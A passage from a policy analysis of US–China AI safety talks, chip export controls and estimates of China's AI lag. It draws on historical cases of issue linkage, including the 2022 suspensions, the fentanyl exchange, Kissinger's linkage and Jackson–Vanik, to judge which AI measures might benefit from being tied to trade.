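The partial easing of controls, which allowed some H200 sales, also came at about the right time. But Fudan University wrote ten days after the summit that Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips, and Beijing is unlikely to have rewarded Washington for chips it was not receiving. Chinese officials may still have valued the gesture, since Fudan described chips in the same article as the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. A record of Chinese negotiators asking for chip approvals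 in return for the channel would settle the question, but neither government has published one.

The choice of venue may explain why the September agreement came quickly. It explains less about why China was willing to talk, because Xi had agreed to the dialogue in May, before the two governments had settled who would attend. If officials outside the economic talks reached an agreement just as quickly, that would suggest the venue matters less than it now seems to.

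### How large is the American lead?

McGuire's and Bessent's arguments both depend on how far behind China is. CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 supported McGuire's figure of eight months, but other groups measure the gap differently. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and compares when American and Chinese models reached the same level. Stanford University's AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) summarises, uses votes from Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers.

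| Estimate | Period | What it compares | Chinese models' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best American and Chinese models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford's AI Index | March 2026 | Top American and Chinese models, by users' votes | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
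| Bloomberg Intelligence | September 2026 | Best American and Chinese models, by benchmark score | 3 percent |

The open-weight figure doesn't strictly measure China's lag, but if the best open-weight models in those months were Chinese, China's average lag on Epoch's index was at most four months.

The percentages are hard to interpret. An Arena score has no natural zero, so being 2.7 percent ahead means little by itself. The difference in points is more useful, because it gives the chance that a voter prefers the American model:

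p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Geopolitechs puts the American model's lead at 27.7 points on ordinary questions and 46.3 on expert ones, which would give it about 54 and 57 percent of votes, respectively, excluding ties. CAISI's tests showed a much wider gap. Both results can be right, because two models that write equally good emails may differ greatly at breaking into a network. The harder tasks matter more for safety talks, so CAISI's measure is the better guide.

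Estimates of China's lag in months depend on which American model is used for comparison, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Companies release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Suppose American models scored 100 in January and 120 in July, and a Chinese model scored 110 in October. China is then three months behind if measured from the July model and nine months behind if measured from the January one. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a lag of about six months.

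Eight months was therefore a reasonable figure when McGuire used it in May, and it was close to Epoch's long-run average. It may be too high for the end of the year, because Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of the gap shrank between May and September. However, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* had interpreted CAISI's results as showing that Chinese models were losing ground.

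Epoch's figures cast some doubt on McGuire's policy. He hopes for a US lead of 18 to 24 months, but the largest Epoch has recorded since 2023 is 14 months, even though chip controls were in force throughout. Those controls had the loopholes he wants to close, however, and the figures don't rule out that China would have drawn level without the controls.

### How much computing power does China make?

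McGuire's 2 percent figure for China's output in 2026 is harder to check because it depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Fudan University's figure looks quite different, with Chinese chips making up more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments in China in 2025.

The two figures cover different years and measure different things. Fudan counts chips sold within China, where American rules keep out the best foreign ones. McGuire compares the computing power of the chips China makes with that of all the chips American companies make. Suppose Chinese customers bought 100 chips, 41 of them Chinese, and each Chinese chip had a fifth of the power of a top American one. Those 41 would have the computing power of about eight top American chips. If American companies made 400 top chips for the whole world in the same year, China's output would have 2 percent of the computing power of theirs.

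This shows only that both figures can be true. But even if China made twice as much as McGuire expects, its output would be about 4 percent of America's. So his broad claim that China makes far less than America is fairly safe, though his exact figure deserves little weight.

The remote-access rule should help show how much China depends on rented American chips. If it depends on them heavily, Chinese developers should fall further behind during 2027, after the data centres' licence deadline in February. If they do not, they either need less computing power than McGuire thinks or have found other ways to get it.

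### Pressure and payment

Weak demand for the H200 makes chip access less useful to offer in exchange for Chinese promises. The approvals reported in May would have let each company buy up to 75,000 chips, or about 750,000 if ten companies bought the maximum. Trump said China had not approved the purchases "because they chose not to" and because it wanted to develop its own chips. Fudan University replies that this reverses cause and effect, because the American conditions deterred buyers. In particular, sending the chips through the United States for testing raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access.

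If Trump is right, better terms would not help much, and Washington has little to offer. If Fudan is right, China still wants computing power, but not on terms that leave it dependent on American decisions. China might then make a safety promise in exchange for chips sold without those terms, but the terms helped make the sale acceptable in Washington.

Chinese companies may also have ordered few H200s because they could rent better American chips abroad. If so, orders should rise once the remote-access rule takes full effect, and the H200 would become a more valuable concession. After the rule came out, Bessent said remote access "has been curtailed", according to AsiaOne, so H200 orders in the spring of 2027 could help test this explanation.

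The controls can still put pressure on Beijing even when an offer to ease them would no longer win concessions. Beijing could turn down American chips for fear that Washington would later cut off the supply, but Chinese developers would still suffer from the shortage. Only more and better Chinese chips would relieve the shortage. Fudan points to signs of progress, including the expansion of advanced production at SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, and DeepSeek V4's ability to run on several kinds of Chinese chip. If this progress continues, the controls will become less useful both as pressure and as something to offer in negotiations, though McGuire expects the opposite for the next few years.

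### What Beijing does for its own reasons

China already restrains its AI companies without any American concession. Since August 2023, it has required companies that offer the public chatbots and similar services to carry out security assessments and register with the authorities. Geopolitechs lists registration, content rules, AI services that imitate people, and copyright in training data among the main concerns of Chinese policymakers and companies. Some Chinese experts ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on safety when it lacks even a basic federal framework.

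Chinese developers must spend time and money complying with these measures, and Beijing adopted them while the chip controls were in force, so the controls have not made it abandon regulation to catch up. But most of the rules deal with the content models produce and how companies treat users. They show that Beijing will act against dangers it sees at home, which could come to include AI-enabled attacks on Chinese banks, but they are weaker evidence that it would act to protect foreigners.

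The Shanghai AI Lab's work comes closer to what Americans want from the talks because it tests for extreme risks. But it is research, and publishing a test does not stop a company from releasing a model that fails it. China's October export proposals would not stop such a release either, because they promise automatic licences for new open-source models.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanges on incidents, testing methods and red teams if both sides take part equally, according to AI Safety in China. But she warns against making AI security "an all-purpose justification" for restricting open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. Her position fits China's domestic record fairly well. China may not need concessions to compare tests, but there is little sign that it would, for its own reasons, stop releasing its strongest models openly.

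### What so few meetings can show

Since 2024 the two governments have confirmed one meeting devoted to AI, one round of trade talks that included it, and several meetings between their presidents. At least five things changed between the Geneva and Manhattan talks, so the record can't show which of them mattered. Chip controls were also in force during all of these meetings, so there is no meeting without them to use as a comparison.

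Chip controls have not stopped China from talking about safety or making modest commitments, which counts against the strongest claims that controls block agreement. China affirmed human control over nuclear weapons in 2024, before Washington had eased any controls. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry protested when Washington told civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The remote-access rule followed in November. Bessent said Xi still agreed in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions.

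This is mildly encouraging for people who want to keep safety talks separate. But neither government has confirmed that the specialist round due in November took place. A cancellation would be the first sign that the new restrictions had damaged the talks, while a delay might only mean that officials were slow to arrange the round.

The months after the November rule should provide better evidence:

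| View | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Handle AI in the economic talks | Trade negotiators settle how the incident channel will work | A tariff dispute stops work on AI |
| Keep safety talks separate | Specialists compare testing methods while the rule stays in force | Chinese delegates cancel over the rule, or spend the meeting on chips |
| Talk while tightening controls | The American lead grows, and China then proposes limits on both countries' models | The lead does not grow, or it grows and China stops talking |
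| Trade chips for safety | China offers to keep powerful weights private if Washington eases the rule | China makes that promise without getting chips, or refuses better chips on good terms |

Within weeks, a cancelled meeting could count against separate talks, but McGuire's policy would take years to test. Neither an angry nor a friendly Chinese response in Miami would therefore show whether he is right.

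China may also keep attending meetings without accepting anything that holds back its companies. Supporters of all four views could explain that outcome, so several more such rounds might do little to show which view is right. A Chinese promise to keep dangerous model weights private would be far more informative, especially if China made it while the November rule was still in force.

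## When does joining issues help a negotiation?

American and Chinese officials have met about AI too rarely to show whether linking it to other issues helps or hurts. But governments have long linked other issues, and the United States and China have done so with each other over drugs, climate and military contacts. Those cases suggest that linkage can secure an agreement one side would otherwise refuse, but mostly adds risk when both sides already want the agreement.

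### Exchange and pressure

In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) noted that most well-publicised proposals for linkage came from countries that were strong on one issue and wanted to use that strength on others. They drew a different reason for linkage from the economic theory of exchange, which is that both countries can gain if each gives way on the issue it cares about less.

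An example with invented numbers illustrates how this could work for AI. A Chinese limit on releasing powerful models benefits the United States by 5 points but sets China back by 2, because Chinese companies lose foreign users. Easier access to chips benefits China by 6 points and sets the United States back by 3.

| | Value to the US | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on models | 5 | −2 |
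| Easier chip access | −3 | 6 |
| Both together | 2 | 4 |

If the issues were negotiated separately, China would refuse the limit and the United States would refuse to ease the controls, but both gain from the package. But if the military value of the chips raised the American cost from 3 to 6, the package would be worth −1 to the United States and there would be no deal.

Washington could also try to get the limit by threatening a new restriction that would make China lose 3. China might accept the limit, since losing 2 is better than losing 3, and the United States would then gain 5 without giving up any chips. But China would be worse off than before the threat, so it would have good reason to drop the limit once the threat weakened.

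Adding issues can also ruin a deal. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) uses a range of international cases to show that a new issue can enlarge the set of terms both sides would accept, or eliminate it. If China insisted on adding a tariff cut worth 2 to itself and −3 to the United States, the package above would be worth 6 to China and −1 to the United States, so the United States would reject it. Sebenius also warned that complexity, organisation and the need for information can disrupt such calculations. A chips-for-safety exchange would need licensing officials, AI testers and trade negotiators to agree on one text.

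Economists who study climate treaties have also proposed linkage as a way to discourage free-riding. A country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost, but every other country shares the benefit, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations*, describe proposals to tie such a treaty to something its members can deny to outsiders, such as joint research or freer trade. Keeping dangerous model weights private resembles cutting emissions, because it also protects countries that have given up nothing. Chip access resembles joint research, because Washington can withhold it. But Carraro and Marchiori add that linkage may reduce cooperation on the other issue, so governments may choose not to use it. If chip access were tied to an AI limit, a country that rejected the limit would lose the chip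 deal too, and American companies would lose the sales.

### Adding risk to something both sides want

Both countries gain from the incident channel, so neither needs a concession in return for accepting it. If the channel is worth 3 to the United States and 2 to China, and has a 90 percent chance of surviving when it is not linked to other issues, its expected value to the United States is 0.9 × 3, or 2.7.

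Now suppose the two governments make the channel depend on a trade deal that has a 60 percent chance of surviving, for reasons unrelated to the channel. The channel then works only if both survive, which has a 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 percent, chance of happening. Its value falls from 2.7 to 1.62 for the United States and from 1.8 to 1.08 for China. To make up for this, the link would have to bring the United States something else worth at least 1.08.

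The same fragility matters less for the limit on models, because there would be no limit without the link. If the package had a 60 percent chance of surviving and both halves stopped together when it failed, it would be worth 1.2 to the United States and 2.4 to China on average. If Washington delivered all the chips first and there was then a 40 percent chance that China would give nothing in return, the average American gain would be zero. Delivering the chips in instalments would reduce that risk.

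The link can also run in only one direction. Washington could make a tariff cut depend on China answering the channel, while both governments promised to keep the channel open even if the tariff deal collapsed. The link would then add risk only to the tariff cut. Neither side can fully guarantee that promise, though, because either government can create a new link at any time by suspending the channel in protest over another issue.

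### Poast's test on European alliances

The many linked deals that succeeded do not show that linking the issues made the difference, so Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, also looked for negotiations that failed. He studied military alliances, which governments usually negotiate separately from trade, so a trade offer in alliance talks was clearly a link.

He took the successful negotiations from a database of treaties and the failed ones from published diplomatic histories, which also record some of the offers. In 1877, for example, the British prime minister offered Austria–Hungary money for an alliance against Russia but failed to secure one. His full dataset covers 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power. Of these, 181 ended in agreement and 127 did not. Only 20 included an economic offer, and 12 of those offers concerned trade.

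Poast matched negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not, based on factors such as the size of the armies and whether a war was near. Between 1860 and 1945, a trade offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. The histories may have missed some offers in talks that failed, which would make linkage look more effective than it was. When he allowed for this, the effect was at most 23 points.

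For the years before 1860 he found the opposite, with trade offers lowering the chance of agreement by 51 points. The sample was so small that this number means little, but his explanation is plausible. He argues that European governments did not value free-trade agreements highly until Britain and France signed one in 1860. An offer helps only if the other side wants it, as weak Chinese demand for the H200 suggests.

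These results may partly reflect governments adding trade to talks that were already going well, which matching cannot rule out completely. They may also apply less to the United States and China, which regard each other as the main threat, than to allies, who have a common enemy. The political scientist James Morrow has argued that an offer of linkage can look like weakness in a crisis, and rivals are more likely than friends to read it that way.

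Linkage may also make an agreement last longer, because a state that breaks an alliance with trade terms also loses the trade. In his doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, Poast examined buffer states, which lie between two hostile rivals and are hard to protect. Buffer states whose alliances included trade terms were invaded less often, and exploited by their allies less often, than those with other arrangements.

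That could raise the incident channel's 90 percent chance of survival. But the linked channel would end if the trade deal did, so even if the link made it perfectly reliable until then, it would be worth only 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, to the United States, less than the 2.7 it is worth unlinked.

### China's suspension of talks in August 2022

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, arrived in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. Three days later China's foreign ministry cancelled or suspended eight kinds of contact with the United States, including climate talks, cooperation against illegal drugs and three sets of military meetings. The climate and drug talks were unrelated to Taiwan, but the military meetings were relevant because they existed partly to prevent clashes at sea. China halted them while its forces were firing missiles into the waters around the island.

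| Contact | When it resumed | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | November 2022 | 3 months |
| Cooperation against illegal drugs | November 2023 | 15 months |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024 | 17 months |
| Talks on military safety at sea | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Talks between regional commanders | September 2024 | 25 months |

China got little in return. The next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California instead of Taipei, which China may count as a success, but American arms sales to Taiwan continued. In July 2024 China used the same tactic over those sales, suspending nuclear arms control talks that had been held only once, in November 2023.

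These precedents are worrying for AI because China stopped discussing shared dangers with the United States over an unrelated dispute. China also seems to have chosen to suspend contacts that Washington valued more than Beijing did. Beijing will therefore be more tempted to suspend an incident channel if American officials appear eager for it.

Beijing froze the climate and military talks but went ahead with an economic agreement that China needed. On 26 August 2022, three weeks after the announcement, the two countries signed an agreement letting American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Without it, those companies risked losing their American listings.

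Bessent's choice to put AI in the economic talks has some support that its defenders have not used. Trade disputes have interrupted those talks only briefly. In April 2025 the two countries raised tariffs on each other above 100 percent, and their negotiators met in Geneva about a month later. That October, Trump threatened another 100 percent tariff three weeks before the trade truce. Tariffs hurt both economies every day, so both governments have a reason to resume talks. Including AI in the economic talks exposes AI discussions to tariff disputes but may protect them from a quarrel over Taiwan.

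A month's interruption would do little harm to an exchange of testing methods, because experts can resume it afterwards. It could do much more harm to the incident channel, because an accident may happen during that month. Even if the channel stays open, one side may not answer. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

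### The fentanyl exchange

The closest precedent for a chips-for-safety exchange involves fentanyl. In 2022 and 2023, fentanyl and similar synthetic opioids killed about 70,000 Americans a year. Mexican gangs made much of the supply from chemicals bought in China, where few people use fentanyl. As with open models, much of the danger fell on people outside China, while Chinese companies would bear much of the cost of preventing it.

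In 2020 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese police ministry's Institute of Forensic Science on the Entity List over abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. The institute was also involved in drug testing, and Chinese officials complained that the listing made cooperation harder. When Biden and Xi met in Woodside in November 2023, they agreed to resume work against illegal drugs. The Commerce Department removed the institute from the list the next day.

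China warned its chemical companies about the fentanyl trade, and a joint US–China working group met in Beijing in January 2024. In September 2024, China began controlling three more chemicals used to make fentanyl. American overdose deaths fell by about a quarter that year, but other changes, including wider use of naloxone, a medicine that reverses overdoses, may explain much of the fall.

The exchange had run for less than 15 months when Trump decided that China was doing too little. He put a 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods in February 2025 and doubled it in March. Beijing retaliated and accused Washington of repaying goodwill with blackmail. It still imposed controls on two more fentanyl ingredients that July. Trump halved the tariff after meeting Xi in Busan in the autumn, and China restricted exports of 13 chemicals to North America. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that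 the emergency law Trump had used did not allow tariffs.

China therefore acted after a US concession and again after US pressure. The case does not prove that one works and the other fails, but both had drawbacks. Washington made a concession to get China to resume cooperation it had suspended in 2022, which showed Beijing that it could gain from suspending cooperation. Washington then added tariffs after China had begun to cooperate, which gave Beijing reason to doubt that the US would keep to agreed terms. Offering a concession for the incident channel, which China accepted without one, could cause the same problems.

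The United States gave up much less by removing the institute from the blacklist than it would by allowing exports of advanced chips. It could also relist the institute, but it could not recover chips after delivery. Critics could still object that the department had listed the institute over Xinjiang and then removed it for an unrelated reason. That objection would be stronger if the United States eased chip controls in exchange for a safety promise, because the chips would still pose a military danger.

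Anyone can read a new Chinese rule on chemicals, but it is hard to see whether the police enforce it. The same would be true of a Chinese rule that required AI companies to test their models.

### Kissinger's linkage

The most famous attempt at linkage began two weeks after Richard Nixon became president. In *Letter From President Nixon to Secretary of Defense Laird* (1969), he wrote that the great issues between Washington and Moscow were "fundamentally interrelated". The previous administration had tried to protect agreements on shared interests from conflicts elsewhere. Nixon thought this might be sound for practical matters such as scientific exchanges, but not for nuclear weapons. He feared that the Soviet Union would use arms talks as a "safety valve" while it caused trouble in the Middle East or Vietnam.

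Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, explained the policy to reporters two days later. In the 1950s, he said, governments had believed they had to settle political disputes before they could limit arms. Arms control experts had then argued that weapons could be treated as a separate problem. About ten years of talks on that basis had produced some agreements, but the number of weapons and the tension had both increased. A critic of separate AI safety talks could similarly argue today that the two governments might exchange warnings while racing to build more dangerous models.

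Nixon kept the link between arms talks and political issues vague, telling congressional leaders that progress on political issues was not "a condition" of progress on arms. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that an American diplomat thought the Soviets were "uneasy as to the real meaning of linkage". Arms talks opened in November 1969 even though Moscow was still supplying North Vietnam. In May 1972 Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before he was due in Moscow, and the Soviet leaders still received him. Xi likewise met Trump in November 2026, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules.

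The Moscow summit produced two arms agreements, which the United States had deliberately linked. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* explains that one froze certain offensive nuclear forces for five years, while the other limited missile defences and had no end date. The missile defence treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Kissinger also wanted trade to give Moscow a stake in good relations. The two governments signed a trade agreement in October 1972, but it never came into force. The bargain that lasted was between two kinds of weapon, which the same experts could negotiate and compare. A similar bargain might be possible within AI. For example, China could keep the weights of its most dangerous models private, and in return the United States could warn Chinese banks early about software flaws that American models had found. This would not involve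 tariffs or chips, although American intelligence agencies might prefer to keep some of those flaws secret.

The United States and the Soviet Union handled nuclear accidents separately from arms limits. In September 1971, eight months before they agreed to limit any weapons, they signed an agreement to notify each other at once of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Their arms control delegations had negotiated it, but the governments did not wait for the rest of the arms talks to finish before signing, even though the US president believed in linkage. The agreement, which had no expiry date, is the nearest Cold War equivalent of the AI incident channel.

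Later arms limits were less secure. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a second treaty on offensive weapons in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never approved it. Skinner (1994), in *Executive and Congressional Use of Security Linkage During the Late 1970s*, argues that American linkage in those years was as much about domestic politics as about Soviet behaviour, and that members of Congress tended to link issues more tightly. A president who promised to keep AI talks separate could therefore face opposition from Congress.

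Kissinger found that a negotiator can sometimes get a concession without making one. *Henry A. Kissinger as Negotiator* (Sebenius and Green, 2014) describes his talks with China's premier, Chou Enlai, over a joint statement. Kissinger objected to two Chinese sentences and offered to remove two American ones in return. "You do not have to trade," Chou told him, and asked him to explain the problem instead. The worst passages were then removed. A safety expert who explains why a certain test is unreliable may similarly get a better test, but explanation is less likely to persuade a government to give up its companies' customers.

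### The Jackson–Vanik amendment

In August 1972 the Soviet Union began charging educated citizens fees to emigrate. *The Jackson-Vanik Amendment* (Pregelj, 2005) reports that the fees could reach tens of thousands of dollars and fell mainly on Jews who wanted to leave for Israel or the United States. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik proposed to deny the Soviet Union normal tariffs and government credits unless it let people leave. Moscow stopped charging the fees before the end of the year.

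So the threat seems to have worked before it became law. But Jackson wanted much more, and Kissinger spent two years looking for a compromise. In October 1974 they exchanged letters, which are in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Anticipated Questions and Answers at Presidential Signing of the Trade Bill*. Kissinger passed on Soviet assurances that officials would not punish people for applying to leave. Jackson replied that he would regard 60,000 visas a year as the minimum standard. The White House then had to explain that the Soviet assurances contained no number.

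Jackson published the letters, and Moscow objected. In December the Soviet news agency released a private protest that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko had given Kissinger in October. According to a Soviet record in the University of Maryland digital archive, Kissinger complained angrily that Moscow should have warned him. President Gerald Ford signed the amendment into law on 3 January 1975. Eleven days later Kissinger announced that the Soviet Union would not bring the 1972 trade agreement into force. Moscow refused a trade status "subject to political conditions" and called the law interference in its domestic affairs.

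Emigration did not reach 60,000 in any year before 1988. The figures below come from the Reagan Library's *Soviet Emigration Highlights*, the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations*, and an encyclopedia article, *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*.

| Year | Jewish emigrants | State of relations |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 34,780 | Trade agreement signed, waiting for Congress |
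| 1974 | 20,200 | Congress debating the amendment |
| 1975 | About 13,200 | Moscow rejects the trade terms |
| 1979 | 51,320 | Second treaty on offensive weapons signed |
| 1984 | 896 | Relations very poor |
| 1990 | 213,042 | Gorbachev seeking better relations |

The law cannot explain the whole fall, because emigration had already dropped by more than 40 percent before it took effect. Supporters of the amendment credit it with the later recovery, since Moscow let more people go when it wanted trade benefits. But Moscow usually wanted those benefits when relations were improving anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the amendment or the better relations led to the recovery.

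The emigration terms also may not have been the reason the trade agreement failed. JTA's *100 Soviet Jews Say Repudiation of Trade Pact with U.S. Not Due* describes a letter whose signers blamed a $300 million limit on American export credits. According to the encyclopedia article, Soviet leaders had hoped for up to $40 billion. If the signers were right, Washington had offered too small a reward for the demanding condition it attached. A chips-for-safety exchange could fail in the same way if Washington offered chips that Beijing did not much want.

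The failure did not spread to everything else. *Soviet Union Eastern Europe*, a CIA intelligence report from that month, found that Moscow was taking steps to reassure the West that it wanted good relations. In July 1975 American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit as planned. Safety talks can survive the collapse of a trade deal if both governments want them to, and this is easier when no document ties the talks to the deal.

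Jackson–Vanik also applied to other communist countries, including China. In 1993 President Bill Clinton made the renewal of China's normal trade status depend on progress on human rights. China did not meet the conditions, but in 1994 Clinton renewed the status and dropped the link. The threat was weak because ending the status would also have hurt American companies. A threat to stop chip sales has a similar weakness if Nvidia has come to depend on them.

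The amendment also outlived its purpose. In 2005, long after the Soviet Union collapsed, the law still required regular findings that Russia allowed emigration, and Congress did not end that requirement until 2012. A law tying chip access to AI safety would be harder for a president to abandon under pressure, which could make the American position more credible. But it might also keep requiring tests set in 2027 after the dangers had changed.

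Moscow considered emigration a domestic matter and did not want to be seen obeying an American law. Beijing would probably react the same way to a public condition on how Chinese companies release AI models. It might prefer to announce such a rule as its own policy while Washington quietly approved chip exports. Congress and outside experts would then struggle to tell whether the two governments had made a deal, and either side could deny it later.

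### Which AI measures could gain from a link?

The useful test is whether both governments would want a measure without being paid for it.

| Measure | Would both want it without payment? | Likely effect of a link |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes, and both have agreed to it | Adds a reason for it to fail |
| Exchange of testing methods | Probably | Adds delay and suspicion |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Yes, by Bessent's account | Adds a reason to withdraw the promise |
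| Keeping dangerous model weights private | China probably would not | Could compensate China for lost users |
| Inspected limits on training | Neither has shown interest | Could help in theory, but at a high price |

Offering chip access is most likely to help in negotiations over dangerous model weights, because China needs a reason to act and a breach would be easy to see. Poast's results suggest that such an offer could make agreement more likely if Beijing wanted the chips. The fentanyl case shows that China will sometimes act against a danger abroad after the United States removes an export control.

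China would need an even stronger incentive to accept inspected limits on training, but linking those limits to chip controls would not solve their main problem, which is verification. More chips might persuade China to sign, but they would also give it more capacity to train models in secret. Washington would want to be able to check compliance before it supplied them.

Testing falls between these cases. China has its own reasons to test whether a model can attack its banks, but less reason to let American experts see the results or repeat the tests. If Washington offers any concessions, it should offer them in exchange for that access.

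Measures that both governments would accept without a concession in return face the opposite risk, that a trade dispute will halt them. This could happen even if neither government meant to punish the other. If the truce lapsed and Beijing called off the next round of economic talks, the AI discussion scheduled for that round would be cancelled too, and the officials who were meant to settle how the incident channel works would be busy with tariffs. In a longer dispute, either government could suspend the AI work on purpose, as China did with climate talks and counter-narcotics cooperation in 2022.

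The governments could lower that risk while leaving Bessent and He in charge. The two men could settle the terms, then hand the daily work to specialists who meet on their own schedule. The governments could also copy the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents by putting the incident channel in a separate document with no expiry date. Neither government has said that the channel depends on the trade truce. Before the truce expires on 10 January, they could confirm in writing that it does not, without giving up any bargaining power over chips or tariffs.
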